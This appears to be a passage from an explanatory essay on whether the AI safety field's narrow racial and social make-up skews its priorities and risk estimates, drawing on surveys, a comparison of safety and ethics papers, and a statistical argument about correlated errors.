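People of many backgrounds worry that AI could cause human extinction. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a statement that ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the Chinese computer scientists Ya-Qin Zhang and Yi Zeng as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Support from researchers in Beijing weakens the suggestion that only affluent white men share the worry, though it is little evidence of who gets hired in London or Berkeley.

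Critics can accept all this and still object to how the field divides its time. Even when two risks are both real, which one researchers study first depends partly on whose lives they know about. Priorities differ, for example, between AI safety and AI ethics, a neighbouring field that concentrates on bias and injustice. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,780 safety papers with those of 1,770 ethics papers. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and existing harms, and the safety papers more with preventing risks from future capabilities. Concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance appeared in both.

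The comparison doesn't show that race causes the difference, because the fields also differ in funding, training and history. In the EA Survey, which tests this more directly, white and non-white respondents supported longtermist causes about equally. Replacing some white members with typical members of colour would therefore barely change the movement's priorities. However, people who think AI risk is a distraction probably never joined, so the survey would miss them.

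A more diverse field might also study the same problems differently. BASE wants to look for blind spots in developers' tests of their models, especially with underrepresented kinds of data. For instance, a safety test written only in American English might miss failures in Yoruba. BASE planned to raise money separately for its ethics programmes, so that donors who care about existential risk could fund only work on that risk.

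BASE also makes a statistical argument. It says that people on current safety teams have similar backgrounds, and may therefore make the same mistakes when they predict how AI could cause harm. Suppose that *n* researchers each estimate a risk, that their errors have the same variance *σ*², and that the correlation between any two people's errors is *ρ*. The variance of the error in their average estimate is:

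*σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*

If *ρ* is 0.5, averaging ten people's estimates reduces the variance to 55% of one person's, and averaging a thousand only reduces it to about 50%. If *ρ* is 0.3, averaging ten reduces it to 37%. A small group with fairly independent errors can therefore be more accurate than a much larger group of people who think alike.

It is much less clear that racial diversity makes people's mistakes less correlated. Transformer describes a community in which funders and researchers share a few buildings, live together and date each other. A Black researcher who trained at MATS, lives in one of those houses and depends on the same donor may make much the same mistakes as everyone else. The donor who commented on the 2020 count recommended hiring directly for different academic backgrounds and political views, and noted that EA organisations employed very few conservatives.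 The person who did the count welcomed this but didn't think it could replace racial diversity, because race can bring experiences that a white man with an unusual degree wouldn't have, such as being the only person of your group in the room and wanting to leave.

BASE's argument is strongest for recruits from outside the existing network, whatever their race. Many of BASE's own recruits start outside that network, but they may lose some of their independence as they join the field's fellowships and move to its main cities.

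### What "white" leaves out

Calling the field white can make its Asian researchers invisible. Asian people made up most of the people of colour in the 2020 count and half of the experts in Pew's survey. They may be common on company safety teams too, if those teams resemble the rest of the industry.

"White" was still a fair description of longtermist organisations in 2020, since 86% of the people on their staff pages appeared to be white. The label also fit because Asian people were scarcer there than in computing generally.

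Wagner's criticism doesn't have this problem because it refers only to Black researchers. Unlike the complaint about "affluent white men", it would still be true of a team that was 60% Asian and 40% white. A large Asian share might not resolve Singh's complaint, because an AI engineer whose parents moved from Delhi to California may know little more than white colleagues do about how AI affects people in India.
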